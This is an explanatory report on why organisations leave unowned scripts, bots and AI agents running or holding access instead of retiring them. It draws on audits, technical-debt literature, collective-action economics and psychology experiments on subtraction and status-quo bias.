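# Why unowned automation persists instead of being retired

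## What unowned automation is and what needs explaining

Organisations rely on a lot of software that does recurring work without anyone starting it, such as scripts that copy figures between systems, jobs that a server runs every night, bots that fill in forms and, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the steps and carries them out using the tools and access it has. Some of this software keeps running after its builders have left or lost interest, and some stops running but keeps its passwords and permissions. Both kinds have costs and risks, yet organisations often leave them in place when they could retire them.

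In an ordinary case, an analyst in a finance department might spend every Monday morning matching payments to open invoices, and then write a script to do it. The script reads the bank's file, compares amounts and reference numbers, marks the matching invoices as paid and emails out a list of the leftovers. It takes two days to write and saves three hours a week. It has no tests, and its only documentation is a comment at the top of the file. Colleagues begin to work from the list, and someone in credit control builds a spreadsheet that depends on it. Eighteen months later the analyst takes a job elsewhere, and the script runs the following Monday as usual. A year later the bank changes its file format slightly, and the script starts matching a few payments a week to the wrong invoice. The staff who notice correct the errors by hand because they don't know whom to ask. Later the company buys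 an accounting package that does its own matching, and the script keeps running alongside it.

Whether a script keeps running after its author leaves depends partly on the platform. Curry (2026), in *If an org admin has left the compnay*, asked other users of Atlassian's workplace software whether a departed administrator's automations would keep working. The accepted answer was that they would, but that any error message would go to the person who had left. By contrast, *Manage orphaned knowledge objects* says that Splunk's data-search software will not run a scheduled report once the owner's account is gone. Some unowned automation therefore persists simply because a software maker chose that default and nobody changed it.

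### What an owner is

In this report, an automation is any program that does recurring work without a person starting each step. Its owner is a named person or team that answers for it, understands it well enough to change it, and has authority to stop it. A deployed automation without such an owner is unowned. Upkeep includes the continuing work of documenting, testing, monitoring and repairing an automation, as well as the risk it carries. Retirement, which engineers also call decommissioning, means switching the automation off for good and removing its code, data and access rights, so a script that no longer runs but whose database password still works has not been retired. The remover is whoever would have to retire the automation and answer for what breaks.

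This definition of ownership is stricter than most software can check. In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for building automated "flows", an orphaned flow is one without a valid owner. The script in Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* finds these flows by checking whether each has at least one owner or co-owner who still exists in the company directory. An administrator can therefore clear the problem by entering a colleague's name, even if the colleague has no idea what the flow does.

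At first, one person usually answers for an automation, understands it and has authority over it, but these can later separate in any order. If the analyst had moved to another department, they might still have understood the script and kept the password, but no longer been responsible for it. A manager who inherits the script may answer to the auditors for it and be able to order it shut off, but be unable to read the code. A colleague who helped write it may take the complaints and know how to fix it, but have no rights on the server where it runs.

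Microsoft's scheme for AI agents deliberately separates responsibility for an agent from the ability to change it. Every agent identity must have a "sponsor", a business representative who decides whether the agent is still needed and can disable it but not change its settings. An "owner", which Microsoft defines more narrowly as a technical administrator who can change the settings, is optional. A "manager" is responsible for the agent within the hierarchy but cannot modify or delete it. The scheme ensures that somebody always answers for the agent and can stop it, but not that anybody can repair it.

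People can also be made responsible for automation without being given the means to oversee it. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) is an audit of the bots at the General Services Administration, the US agency that handles federal property and purchasing. A bot here is a program that imitates a person's clicks and typing in existing software. Agency policy required each bot's custodian to review its activity logs every week, but managers told the auditors that custodians had never had access to the logs. The agency dropped the weekly review from its policy in February 2023.

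Understanding is the hardest of these things to hand over. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program, meaning the ability to explain how it relates to the work it serves, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand fits what is already there. In one of Naur's cases, a motivated group set out to extend another group's compiler, with the annotated code, full documentation and written design discussions to guide them. Several of their major proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The original authors spotted this at once. Later programmers worked on the extended compiler without that help, and after about ten years its original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

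If Naur is right, better handover notes would not have saved the invoice script. That may be too strong a claim for a program of a few hundred lines, which a competent successor can read in an afternoon. But the successor cannot tell from the code why the analyst let one customer's payments match on amount alone.

### Three states that look alike from outside

People use the terms "abandoned automation" and "zombie automation" for at least three different conditions, and an explanation that fits one can be quite wrong for another.

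An automation may be **running and useful but not understood**. Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved. A dead program may go on producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Google admits, in a published chapter on how it removes obsolete systems, that it has projects that people still actively use "but that nobody clearly owns or maintains". Such a program keeps running because people need it, but it is harder to explain why none of them pays someone to learn how it works. The remedy is a new owner, who will have to rebuild the understanding or, as Naur preferred, throw the code away and solve the problem afresh. Retiring the program without a replacement would be a mistake.

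The invoice script entered a different condition, **running and useless**, when the accounting package took over its job. Here the question is why the script still runs, and the remedy is to retire it. But useless automation is hard to tell from useful automation. Age is a poor guide. Google gives the example of LaTeX, a typesetting system that is decades old and rarely changes but is not obsolete. Organisations also don't always measure what their automations achieve, and without those measurements a list of bots doesn't show which ones save time. In 2023 the GSA Office of Inspector General examined the agency's claim that its bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year. It found that nobody had checked the hours with the people who used the bots or tracked what the bots cost. The agency has since fixed this, according to the office's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*.

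Automation can also be **dormant with its access intact**, meaning that it is still enabled and holds working credentials but has not run for some stated period. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports figures from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of its customers' AI agents over twelve weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Roughly a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company by a request whose sender the agent could not verify. The sample covers only the vendor's customers, so it may not represent other companies, and the figures depend on the period chosen. An agent that prepares a quarterly report sits idle for about 90 days at a time, so it can be counted in the 76% even though nothing is wrong with it. The 180-day threshold should exclude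 that agent, but it can still include one that prepares the annual accounts.

Usefulness and running costs explain little about why dormant automation persists. Almost the only drawback of keeping it is risk, so the main question is why nobody removed the access. The General Services Administration had decommissioned 24 bots with 56 custodians between them, but for 55 of the custodians it had not withdrawn access within the auditors' 14-day limit. The programme's director explained to the auditors that nobody had considered how to decommission bots when the programme began. The agency replied that it disables unneeded bots promptly, which reduces the danger. The access in this case belonged to people, whereas the agents in the Arrakis figures hold it themselves, but the remedy is similar in both cases, which is to withdraw the rights or have them expire. This doesn't require understanding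 the code, and it is easier to reverse than deletion if somebody still needs the automation.

### Technical debt, and who repays it

Software engineers call work put off in this way technical debt, a shortcut that saves effort now and makes later changes take more work. This wider notion grew out of a comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which described how a small firm built software for managing short-term investments. It compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development, provided the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest.

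*An initial Theory to Understand and Manage Requirements Engineering Debt in Practice* (2022) defines the terms more exactly, dividing the total cost of a debt into a fixed principal and interest that depends on time. The principal is the work of fixing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it causes until someone fixes it. If the principal is P hours and the interest is r hours a month, clearing the debt after t months takes P + rt hours in total, while leaving it alone for the same period takes rt hours.

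Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst skipped three days of testing and documentation on the invoice script, so the principal P is 24 hours. The interest is close to zero while the analyst is still there, because they know the script by heart. After they leave, colleagues lose two hours a month to wrong matches and guesswork. If the company retires the script within a year, skipping those three days was the right decision for everyone. If the script runs for another five years, the company has lost 120 hours to save 24. The principal will also have grown, because documentation is harder to write once the person who remembers the reasons has gone.

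*A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) states that technical debt is only a problem if someone plans to change the affected system. An unowned script whose surroundings never change could therefore run for years without accruing interest. The debt metaphor also fits dormant agents badly, because nobody wants to change them and the danger is what they can access.

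The metaphor's main fault here, though, is that it assumes the borrower repays. That assumption held for Cunningham's team, whose members each kept a general knowledge of the entire program, but not for the analyst, who saved the 24 hours and spent none of the 120. Allman (2012) wrote in *Managing Technical Debt* that this is perhaps the most pernicious difference from financial debt, because whoever takes on technical debt can usually leave other people to repay it, which encourages taking on more. An engineer interviewed for *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) made the same point about documentation: "the one writing [documentation] typically isn't the user of it".

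Verraes (2016) argues in *The Repair/Replace Heuristic for Legacy Software* that an organisation has no incentive to control its technical debt, because it is both creditor and debtor and no outside lender, such as a bank, demands repayment. That seems too strong. A sole trader who writes a sloppy script and has to live with it is also both creditor and debtor, and has every reason to tidy up. The incentive weakens when the organisation contains many people and the person who creates the debt isn't the one who has to deal with it later.

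Even in large organisations, the person who takes a shortcut sometimes stays long enough to face the consequences. Allman describes how the head of information technology at the University of California, Berkeley, declined to spend a million dollars upgrading an email system that had about a year left to run. The system failed in November 2011, and the same official publicly took responsibility for the decision. Fowler writes in *Technical Debt* that shortcuts start to slow a development team within weeks rather than months, soon enough to affect the people who took them while they are still working on the system.

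People take shortcuts for reasons other than expecting someone else to fix the problems later. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 653 practitioners in six countries, who cited deadlines most often as a cause of technical debt. A deadline could lead a programmer to take on debt that the same programmer will have to fix.

### The claim and its rivals

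This report tests the claim that unowned automation persists mainly because building it benefits the builder, while the work of documenting, testing and removing it falls to other people, none of whom gains enough from retiring it to take that on. The next section turns this claim into a formal model. There are three serious alternative explanations.

A rival explanation is that unowned automation persists because it is still worth having, so there is often nothing to fix. Allman points out that repaying a technical debt is pointless if the interest will never exceed the cost of repayment, and Google warns that a badly managed removal can cost more than leaving the old system alone. This explains why programs that are useful but not understood persist, but not why useless ones do. It also depends on whose benefit counts, because a script may be worth keeping for credit control but not for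 the company as a whole, once the hours other departments spend dealing with the problems it causes are included.

**Nobody knows it exists.** People cannot retire automation they have never heard of. If ignorance were the main cause, a good inventory would largely solve the problem. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2021) traces what happened after the discovery of 27 "shadow IT" systems, which business departments had set up outside the IT department's control. Some organisations phased the system out or replaced it, while others kept it under the management of either IT or the business. Discovery evidently lets organisations decide what to do with a system, but they do not always choose to retire it. The ignorance may itself result from incentives, because nobody rewarded the analyst for entering the script in a register.

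**Removal is too risky, whoever bears the loss.** The more users a system has, the more likely it is that some depend on it in ways nobody intended, which Google's engineers call Hyrum's Law. People discover these dependencies when they switch the system off. Even a sole trader who wrote, used and paid for a script might leave it alone for that reason. This explanation is easy to confuse with the main claim, because both involve fear of breakage. Caution is correct if the likely damage to the whole organisation exceeds the likely saving. The main claim, about incentives, applies when the saving is larger but the person who removes the system would be blamed for an outage and get no credit for the saving.

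No single kind of evidence can decide between these explanations. A formal model can show whether the claim is coherent and what it predicts, but not whether the predictions are true. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as a general human reluctance to remove things, but they usually use small tasks with little at stake. Records of code, servers and agents show how much is unused and for how long, but seldom why. Surveys and interviews give the reasons people are willing to state. Company histories and audits show the work of removal in detail, but only in cases that somebody thought worth writing up. The closest thing to a direct test is an organisation that changes who pays for removal and nothing else. If the claim is right, retirements should then increase, even though the automations are as useful, visible and risky to remove as before.

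## How incentives can keep automation running: the theory

The person who builds an automation and the person who might later remove it each look at their own costs, which can be very different from the organisation's. A small model, using only invented dollar figures, shows how large the difference can get.

### The decision to build

Suppose an automation gives its builder a benefit worth b dollars a year, and its upkeep costs u dollars a year. The builder bears only a share s of that upkeep, where s is between 0 and 1. The builder comes out ahead whenever

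b > s·u

but the organisation comes out ahead only when

b > u.

Suppose a script saves its builder b a year and costs u a year to maintain, of which the builder bears a share s. If b lies between s·u and u, the builder writes the script and the organisation loses money. For example, if upkeep is $10,000 a year and the builder bears 5% of it, or $500, a script that saves the builder $3,000 a year is well worth writing for the builder but costs the organisation a net $7,000 a year.

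These inequalities leave out the cost of building, which the builder usually pays. Including it would rule out some of the worst cases. They also leave out benefits to other people, such as the useful list that credit control got from the analyst's invoice script without paying for it. Where such benefits are large, people build too little automation, so the model doesn't show that organisations have too much of it overall.

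The share s can also change suddenly. It fell from nearly 1 to 0 when the analyst with the invoice script left the company. Someone who expects to stay for ten years therefore has much more reason to write a script that is easy to maintain than someone who expects to leave within a year.

### The decision to remove

Later the benefit falls from b to b', perhaps because a new accounting package does most of the same work. If b' is below u, the organisation wastes u − b' every year that the automation runs. But the work of retirement has a cost too, R, which includes finding out what the automation does and who relies on it. There is also a probability p that the removal breaks something and causes a loss L. If the automation would otherwise run for another T years, the organisation gains from retirement when

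(u − b')·T > R + p·L.

Now suppose that N departments share the saving equally, while the department that does the removal pays for the work and answers for any loss. That department gains only when

(u − b')·T/N > R + p·L.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Upkeep per year | $10,000 |
| b' | Remaining benefit per year | $2,000 |
| T | Years the automation would otherwise run | 5 |
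| R | Cost of investigating and carrying out the removal | $12,000 |
| p | Probability that removal causes a loss | 5% |
| L | Size of that loss | $100,000 |
| N | Departments sharing the saving | 20 |

In the example, retiring the script saves $8,000 a year, or $40,000 over five years. It costs $17,000, made up of $12,000 in work and an expected loss of $5,000, so the organisation would be $23,000 better off. But each department's share of the five-year saving is $2,000, and whichever department did the job would bear the full $17,000. So the script keeps running, even if all 20 departments know about it and agree that it is nearly useless and on how risky retiring it is. For one department to gain by acting alone, the total saving would have to exceed $340,000, which would take more than 42 years.

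An outage hurts other departments too, so the remover may not bear the whole loss. But even if the remover bears only a twentieth of the expected loss, or $250, the job still costs that department $12,250 for a gain of $2,000. Blame matters more when the work is trivial. Revoking a dormant agent's password might take ten minutes, but whoever does it may be blamed if the quarterly accounts are late as a result.

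By the same arithmetic, an organisation is sometimes right to leave an automation alone. With the other figures unchanged, retirement isn't worthwhile if the remaining benefit is above $6,600 a year, if the chance of a loss is above 28%, or if the organisation will replace the whole system within about two years anyway. So people who think old automation persists because it is useful, or because removing it is dangerous, can accept the model and disagree about the typical values of b' and p.

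Equal shares are a simplification. The remaining $2,000 a year might all go to credit control. Retiring the automation would then lose that department $10,000 over five years and save it only $2,500 in upkeep, while the other 19 departments would save $2,500 each. The total saving would still be $40,000, but credit control would have a reason to object, and no other department would save enough to insist on retirement.

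A more serious objection is that departments have a common boss. The chief executive answers for all 20 of them, so at that level N is 1 and the $23,000 is worth having. But $23,000 is too small a sum for the head of a large company to look into. Removing 500 such scripts would be worth $11.5 million, which might justify a removal programme, but someone would first have to add up the individual gains. The incentive explanation therefore suits a large organisation with many small automations better than one with a single expensive automation that everybody complains about.

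### Olson and the size of the group

The condition for the remover is a version of a much older result. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people in a large group will not act to further a shared interest, even when they all agree that the work should be done, unless something forces or separately rewards them. This is because each member benefits from a common good whether or not they helped to provide it.

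Under Olson's condition, one member provides the good alone when F > C/V, where F is that member's share of the group's gain, C is the total cost and V is the group's total gain. In the example, C/V is 17,000/40,000, or 0.425, while each department's share is 0.05. With equal shares, a department would act alone only if there were two or fewer departments.

Unequal shares of the saving make retirement more likely. Suppose one team pays for the servers and would receive half the saving. It would retire the script, because it would spend $17,000 and gain $20,000. Everyone else would receive the other $20,000 without contributing. Olson described this as a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large member still does too little, because it ignores what the others would gain. If the total saving were $30,000, the server team's half would be $15,000, so it would leave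 the script running, even though the company would gain $13,000 overall from removing it.

The 20 departments could also each contribute $850 towards removal and end up $1,150 better off. But a department that refuses to contribute still gets its $2,000 if the others go ahead. Two departments could settle this in a short conversation, but 20 probably won't organise a collection for $1,150 each. In the encyclopaedia entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) gives two solutions, which are a small enough group or "selective incentives" that reward people who contribute or punish people who don't. For example, a company might count retirements in an engineer's performance review.

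Political scientists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Giberson (2010) points out that Olson set out the logic without quite using those words, and that E. E. Schattschneider had already described it in a study of US tariffs. By Schattschneider's account, the interests for and against a tariff were about equal in theory, but nearly all the pressure on Congress came from supporters. James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs are each concentrated or diffuse, as The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) recalls. A Stanford GSB course handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), lists the names for the four combinations. Building an automation resembles "client politics", where a few people gain and many share the cost. Retiring one, like closing a tax loophole, resembles "entrepreneurial politics", where a few people bear the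 cost of something that benefits many.

### Underinvestment in work that others will use

The removal cost R depends partly on what the builder did years earlier. Suppose that spending $3,000 on documentation at the start would cut R from $12,000 to $5,000. The organisation would gain a net $4,000 if it eventually retired the script, but the builder would pay the $3,000 and get none of the $7,000 saving.

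Besanson (2026), in *The Data Hydration Gap*, built a formal model of a similar choice in companies where each business area, or domain, prepares its own datasets and other domains may reuse them. Each of N domains chooses the quality, q, and generality, g, of its data, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Generality means how easily outsiders can use the data, and includes documentation, standard formats and stable interfaces. A domain pays for its own generality but benefits only to the extent that generality improves its own analysis.

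The domain therefore chooses

g = (αβ − κ/q)/γ

or zero if that comes out negative. Here α is the value of the domain's own analysis and β is how much generality improves it. The cost of generality has a basic part, κ, and a part that rises ever more steeply at a rate set by γ. Someone choosing for the whole organisation would add (N − 1)λ to the part in brackets, where λ is the value of the data to each other domain. The shortfall is (N − 1)λ/γ, as long as neither choice is up against the limits of the scale.

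The value to others, λ, doesn't affect the domain's own choice, so the domain has no more reason to document its data when they become more useful to other people. If αβ is less than κ/q in every domain, nobody makes any data reusable, which Besanson calls the "data mesh trap".

Besanson assumes that all domains are identical, know every value in the model and choose once, at the same time. Real teams deal with each other repeatedly, so some might document more to avoid a reputation for leaving a mess. They also often don't know who will come to depend on their work, which could increase the shortfall. When Besanson lets domains differ, the shortfall is largest for those whose data other domains value most.

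The model also contains a striking claim about technical debt, which is that it grows with the square of the number of domains. Where one domain's data aren't reusable, every other domain that needs them must build its own connection. If τ is the cost of a connection and P measures how far each domain needs each other domain's data, total debt is

τ·q·P·N(N − 1).

Five domains have 20 possible connections, and 20 domains have 380. This formula holds only if every domain chooses g = 0, all have the same quality, and P stays constant as the organisation grows. The last condition is the most doubtful. If each domain needs data from three others regardless of the company's size, debt grows only in proportion to N.

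Besanson adds that debt grows less than quadratically if domains choose some generality. That doesn't seem to follow when the domains are identical, because the level of generality, g, that each would choose doesn't depend on N. The debt would be multiplied by 1 − g but would still grow quadratically.

Besanson's example of a company with 12 domains also contains a mistake. Each domain chooses zero generality, and Besanson gives the best level for the company as 0.58, but the paper's own formula gives about 10. Since generality cannot exceed 1, the best level is 1. The example still shows a large shortfall, but it is 1 rather than 0.58.

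In the model, a subsidy equal to the value that others receive corrects the problem exactly. Besanson warns that a company would have to know that value and check how reusable the data are, because domains could otherwise collect the subsidy for data that only appear reusable. A bonus for retiring bots could fail in the same way if staff retired the easy ones and left the costly ones running.

### When firefighting crowds out removal

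A team can also let old automation pile up when it bears all of the upkeep itself. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. A team that is missing its targets can work more hours or spend time improving the process. Improvement has a more lasting effect, but it takes time from today's work and the benefits come later. So the team skips maintenance and documentation. Output rises at once, while the damage takes months to appear. Then the process deteriorates, the team falls further behind, and it has even less time for maintenance, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

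Managers often misread the effect of pressure on their staff. In one of the article's examples, a manager demands output that needs six more hours of work per person each week. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Companies then promote the people who rescue failing projects, while those who prevented a failure have nothing to show for it. An engineer at a car company complained about this in the remark that gave the article its title.

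A busy team puts off retiring old scripts. In an invented example, a support team has 40 hours a week for old scripts. Each one needs 1.5 hours of repairs a week, retiring one takes 40 hours, and another script falls out of use every four weeks. With 20 old scripts, repairs take 30 hours, and the remaining ten are just enough to retire one script every four weeks, so the backlog stays the same size. With 16 scripts, the team has 16 hours left after repairs and gradually clears the backlog. With 24, it has only four hours left, retires one script every ten weeks, and falls behind until repairs fill the whole week. Two teams with the same staff and incentives can therefore end up differently, one with no backlog and the other with time only for repairs, because one started with a few more scripts.

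Getting out of the trap makes things worse for a while. At British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of an improvement programme. The refinery's pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12. The chemicals company Du Pont had used an earlier version of the programme, in which staff played a simulation game that let them experience the effects of neglected maintenance in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted it, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. The result is encouraging, but Repenning and Sterman don't report that Du Pont chose the plants at random, so the adopters may already have been keener to improve.

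A team at the Lima refinery spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. For eight years, its members had known about the problem and how to fix it. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time or money for improvement. An economist might reply that none of the $1.5 million went to the people who would have had to do the work. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, since training can correct a mistaken belief without changing who gets the savings.

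### When waiting is the right decision

Even if one person builds, uses and pays for a script, they may be right to keep it while it loses money. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that faces an unpredictable price and must pay both to enter a market and to leave it. The firm shouldn't leave as soon as the price falls below its running costs. Staying postpones the exit cost, and the interest the firm earns on that money justifies accepting a small loss, while the chance that the price will recover justifies accepting a larger one.

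Likewise, a firm outside the market should wait to enter until the price is well above its running costs. At prices between the exit and entry thresholds, firms already in the market stay in and firms outside stay out. Economists call this hysteresis: the present state depends on history as well as present conditions. Dixit found a substantial effect even when the costs of entry and exit were small. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) used the idea to explain why firms stay in business for long periods despite operating losses.

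Suppose a script brings its sole owner $8,000 a year, needs $10,000 a year in upkeep and would cost a total of $4,000 to retire. If those figures held for five years, retiring it would avoid $10,000 in losses for $4,000. But after the first year, a change in the business will move the benefit to either $14,000 or $2,000 a year for the remaining four years, with equal chances. An owner who retires the script now and can't rebuild it loses $4,000. An owner who waits loses $2,000 in the first year, then either keeps a script that earns a net $16,000 over four years or pays $4,000 to retire it. On average, waiting gains $4,000, which is $8,000 better than retiring the script immediately.

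Waiting is more valuable when switching the script off is harder to reverse. If the owner could switch it off and on again for free, it would be better to switch it off at once and save the first year's $2,000. Waiting also makes sense only if the script has a real chance of becoming useful again. The invoice script had little chance of that once the accounting package had taken over its job, so option value can't explain why it ran for years afterwards. Waiting doesn't tell the owner much about hidden dependencies either.

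Dixit's analysis also implies that people should think harder before building automation if they will have to pay to remove it. An analyst who expects to leave before it is removed doesn't have this reason for caution, because someone else will bear the exit cost.

### Walking away from a debt

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, applied similar reasoning to shortcuts in early-stage software. A startup doesn't yet know whether anybody wants its product. If nobody does, the startup throws the code away and never has to fix it. A shortcut that would take 24 hours to fix therefore adds less than 24 hours of expected work.

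The paper, which is entirely theoretical, uses φ for the chance that the company will eventually commit to the product and have to fix the shortcut, discounted for the delay. If the shortcut causes no extra work in the meantime, the best policy is to leave it until the company commits. If it does cause extra work, fixing it early is worthwhile when each hour of repair is expected to save more than 1 − φ hours of that work. For example, if φ is 0.25, putting off 24 hours of documentation means an expected six hours of work later, after discounting. Writing it now makes sense only if it would save more than 18 hours of extra work in the meantime.

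This is a reasonable defence of the analyst who didn't document a quick script, since many quick scripts don't last. In the model, though, abandoning the product means discarding the code, which costs nothing and eliminates the debt. But the analyst who changed jobs left the invoice script running, so the company kept paying for its upkeep and would still have to pay R to remove it.

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari also limit their argument, classing a debt as "toxic" if it imposes a cost for as long as it exists, whether the product succeeds or fails. An unpatched security flaw is one of their examples. A dormant agent with a working password is a similar case. In mature systems φ is close to 1, so putting repairs off brings almost no discount. They also warn that prototypes often become essential without anyone reconsidering the original shortcuts, and suggest reviewing a shortcut when the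 first outsider comes to depend on it. For the invoice script, that would have been when credit control built its spreadsheet.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Almost any of these explanations could account for an old script on a forgotten server. They differ in how the number of retirements should change when an organisation changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | If the costs of removal fall on the wrong people | If the automation is still worth having | If nobody knows it exists | If removal is too risky |
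|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central team pays for removal and answers for failures | More | No change | No change | No change |
| Staff get a full list of automations and their use | Little change | No change | More | No change |
| Tests show that removal is safer than people thought | Little change, unless the cost falls below the remover's share of the saving | No change | No change | More |
| One department pays all the upkeep and keeps all the saving | More | No change | No change | No change |

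Explanations for why old automation persists differ most in what they predict under central funding. If incentives are the cause, a centrally funded team in the worked example should retire automations whose total saving is between $17,000 and $340,000, because removing them is worthwhile for the company but not for a single department. If most old automation is instead useful or too dangerous to touch, a central team with the same information should examine it and leave it running. In practice, such teams often also bring a new inventory and better tests, so it is hard to tell which change had the effect. A team that gets credit for every removal but isn't held responsible for outages could also remove too much.

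Better testing should affect a sole owner differently from a department with a small share of the saving. Suppose tests cut the estimated chance of a loss from 40% to 5%. For a sole owner, retiring the automation goes from losing $12,000 to gaining $23,000, so the owner should retire it. For one department among 20, the cost of removal falls from $52,000 to $17,000, which is still far more than its $2,000 share of the saving, so the department should leave the automation running.

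If people are sensibly waiting for uncertainty to clear, they should retire an automation soon after it clears, for instance once the replacement has produced a full set of annual accounts. If incentives are the cause, the automation should keep running long after that. If the capability trap is the cause, a team that is given less other work should start retiring more automations after a delay, even though who pays and who gets the saving haven't changed.

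Finally, among automations that are equally useful and equally hard and risky to remove, those that one team pays to maintain should disappear sooner than those that many teams pay to maintain. This comparison needs care because an automation that many departments pay for is often one that many rely on, and that reliance alone makes it riskier to remove.

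## Experiments on removing things and taking over other people's code

The model in the previous section assumes that people notice when removing something would be worthwhile, and psychologists have tested whether they do. Two recent trials with programmers are relevant to a later step in the argument, about what a builder leaves for the next person when AI helps write the code.

### Overlooking removal

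When people try to improve something, they tend to think first of adding to it, and often settle on an addition before considering what they could remove. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) showed this with puzzles, Lego structures, essays and travel plans.

Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes one of the experiments, in which researchers offered 197 people on a university quad a dollar each to repair a Lego structure. A flat roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar, and participants had to steady it so that it wouldn't crush a figurine standing below. They could add blocks to share the load, or remove the single block and let the roof sit directly on the pillar. The researchers told everyone that each added piece would cost ten cents. Of the 98 people told only this,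 40 (41%) removed the block, compared with 60 of the 99 (61%) who were also told that removing pieces was free.

UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* reports that the researchers quizzed both groups and found that both already knew removal was free, so the reminder seems to have worked by bringing the option to mind.

In this task the participant kept the whole saving, removal was free, and there was no one to complain afterwards. Someone who added three bricks, a common solution, earned 70 cents instead of a dollar. In the model's terms, one person bore all the costs and received all the benefits, yet most people in the first group still chose the worse option. So some useless automation would probably survive even if every script had one owner who bore all its costs. Finding useless scripts, whether a sole trader's folder of them or a company's thousands, therefore wouldn't show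 whether the incentive explanation is right.

Participants in other experiments were more likely to add when they were distracted. That suggests the overworked teams in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap may fail to retire things partly because they don't think of it, as well as because they lack the time. In a version of a grid puzzle where removing squares was the better solution, people removed squares more often if they had first done three practice rounds.

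The researchers also looked at suggestions that people had sent to the new leader of an organisation, and counted eight additions for every removal. This is closer to office life than Lego is, but harder to interpret, because people may have overlooked removals or may have thought of them and kept quiet. Incentives could explain why they would keep quiet. Adams told UVA Today that it is easier to demonstrate a contribution by adding something. Hal Arkes, a decision researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while cutting has "serious downsides".

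Other researchers have had mixed success repeating the results. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, by Fillon and colleagues in 2022, whose participants came up with 1,155 ideas for adding and 297 for removing. In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) gave 55 Swedish and American adults a grid puzzle and found no preference for adding on the patterns that didn't hint at either solution (p = 0.653). In their version of the Lego task, they found a bias only when they grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Americans made up most of that combined group, and Swedes made up most of those who only removed. Their samples were small, so they could have missed a moderate bias, but the result makes it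 unsafe to assume that the Lego figures apply to engineers deciding about servers.

The original team also found that people readily removed things that were obviously out of place, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich. A commentary published with the study, *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), points out that when people imagine how events could have gone differently, they are more likely to undo something they did than to add something they didn't do. If that applies here, the analyst who wrote the invoice script might have thought of withdrawing it. The colleagues who inherited it had no action of their own to undo, and a list that arrives by email every Monday doesn't look out of place.

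The company in that example bought an accounting package to match payments, and the package did so without anyone having to think about switching off the script. If overlooking is the main cause of such cases, requiring project plans to list what the new system replaces should increase retirements, even if the burden of retiring things falls on the same people as before. Under the incentive explanation, staff would list the script and still leave it running.

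### Preferring to leave things alone

Even when removal is an option, people favour what is already in place. In the experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), people stuck with the existing arrangement disproportionately often. University faculty members also showed a substantial bias towards the status quo when choosing their own health plans and retirement programmes.

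In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans, after registering their plans in advance. They found strong support for the bias in the scenarios about dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing between college jobs, but not in the fourth. So far, the status quo bias has replicated better than the results of the subtraction experiments.

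Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so a preference for the status quo is easily confused with a reluctance to act. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with scenarios in which something would change unless a person acted. Participants still preferred inaction. They also reacted more strongly to a bad outcome if an action had caused it, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. In a matching task that didn't require anyone to act, the status quo bias disappeared. Ritov and Baron concluded that status quo bias comes at least partly from omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action.

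A dormant agent's password that works until someone revokes it persists whether people are attached to the status quo or merely reluctant to act. If the password lapses unless someone renews it, people who are attached to the status quo should renew it, while those who are merely reluctant to act should let it lapse.

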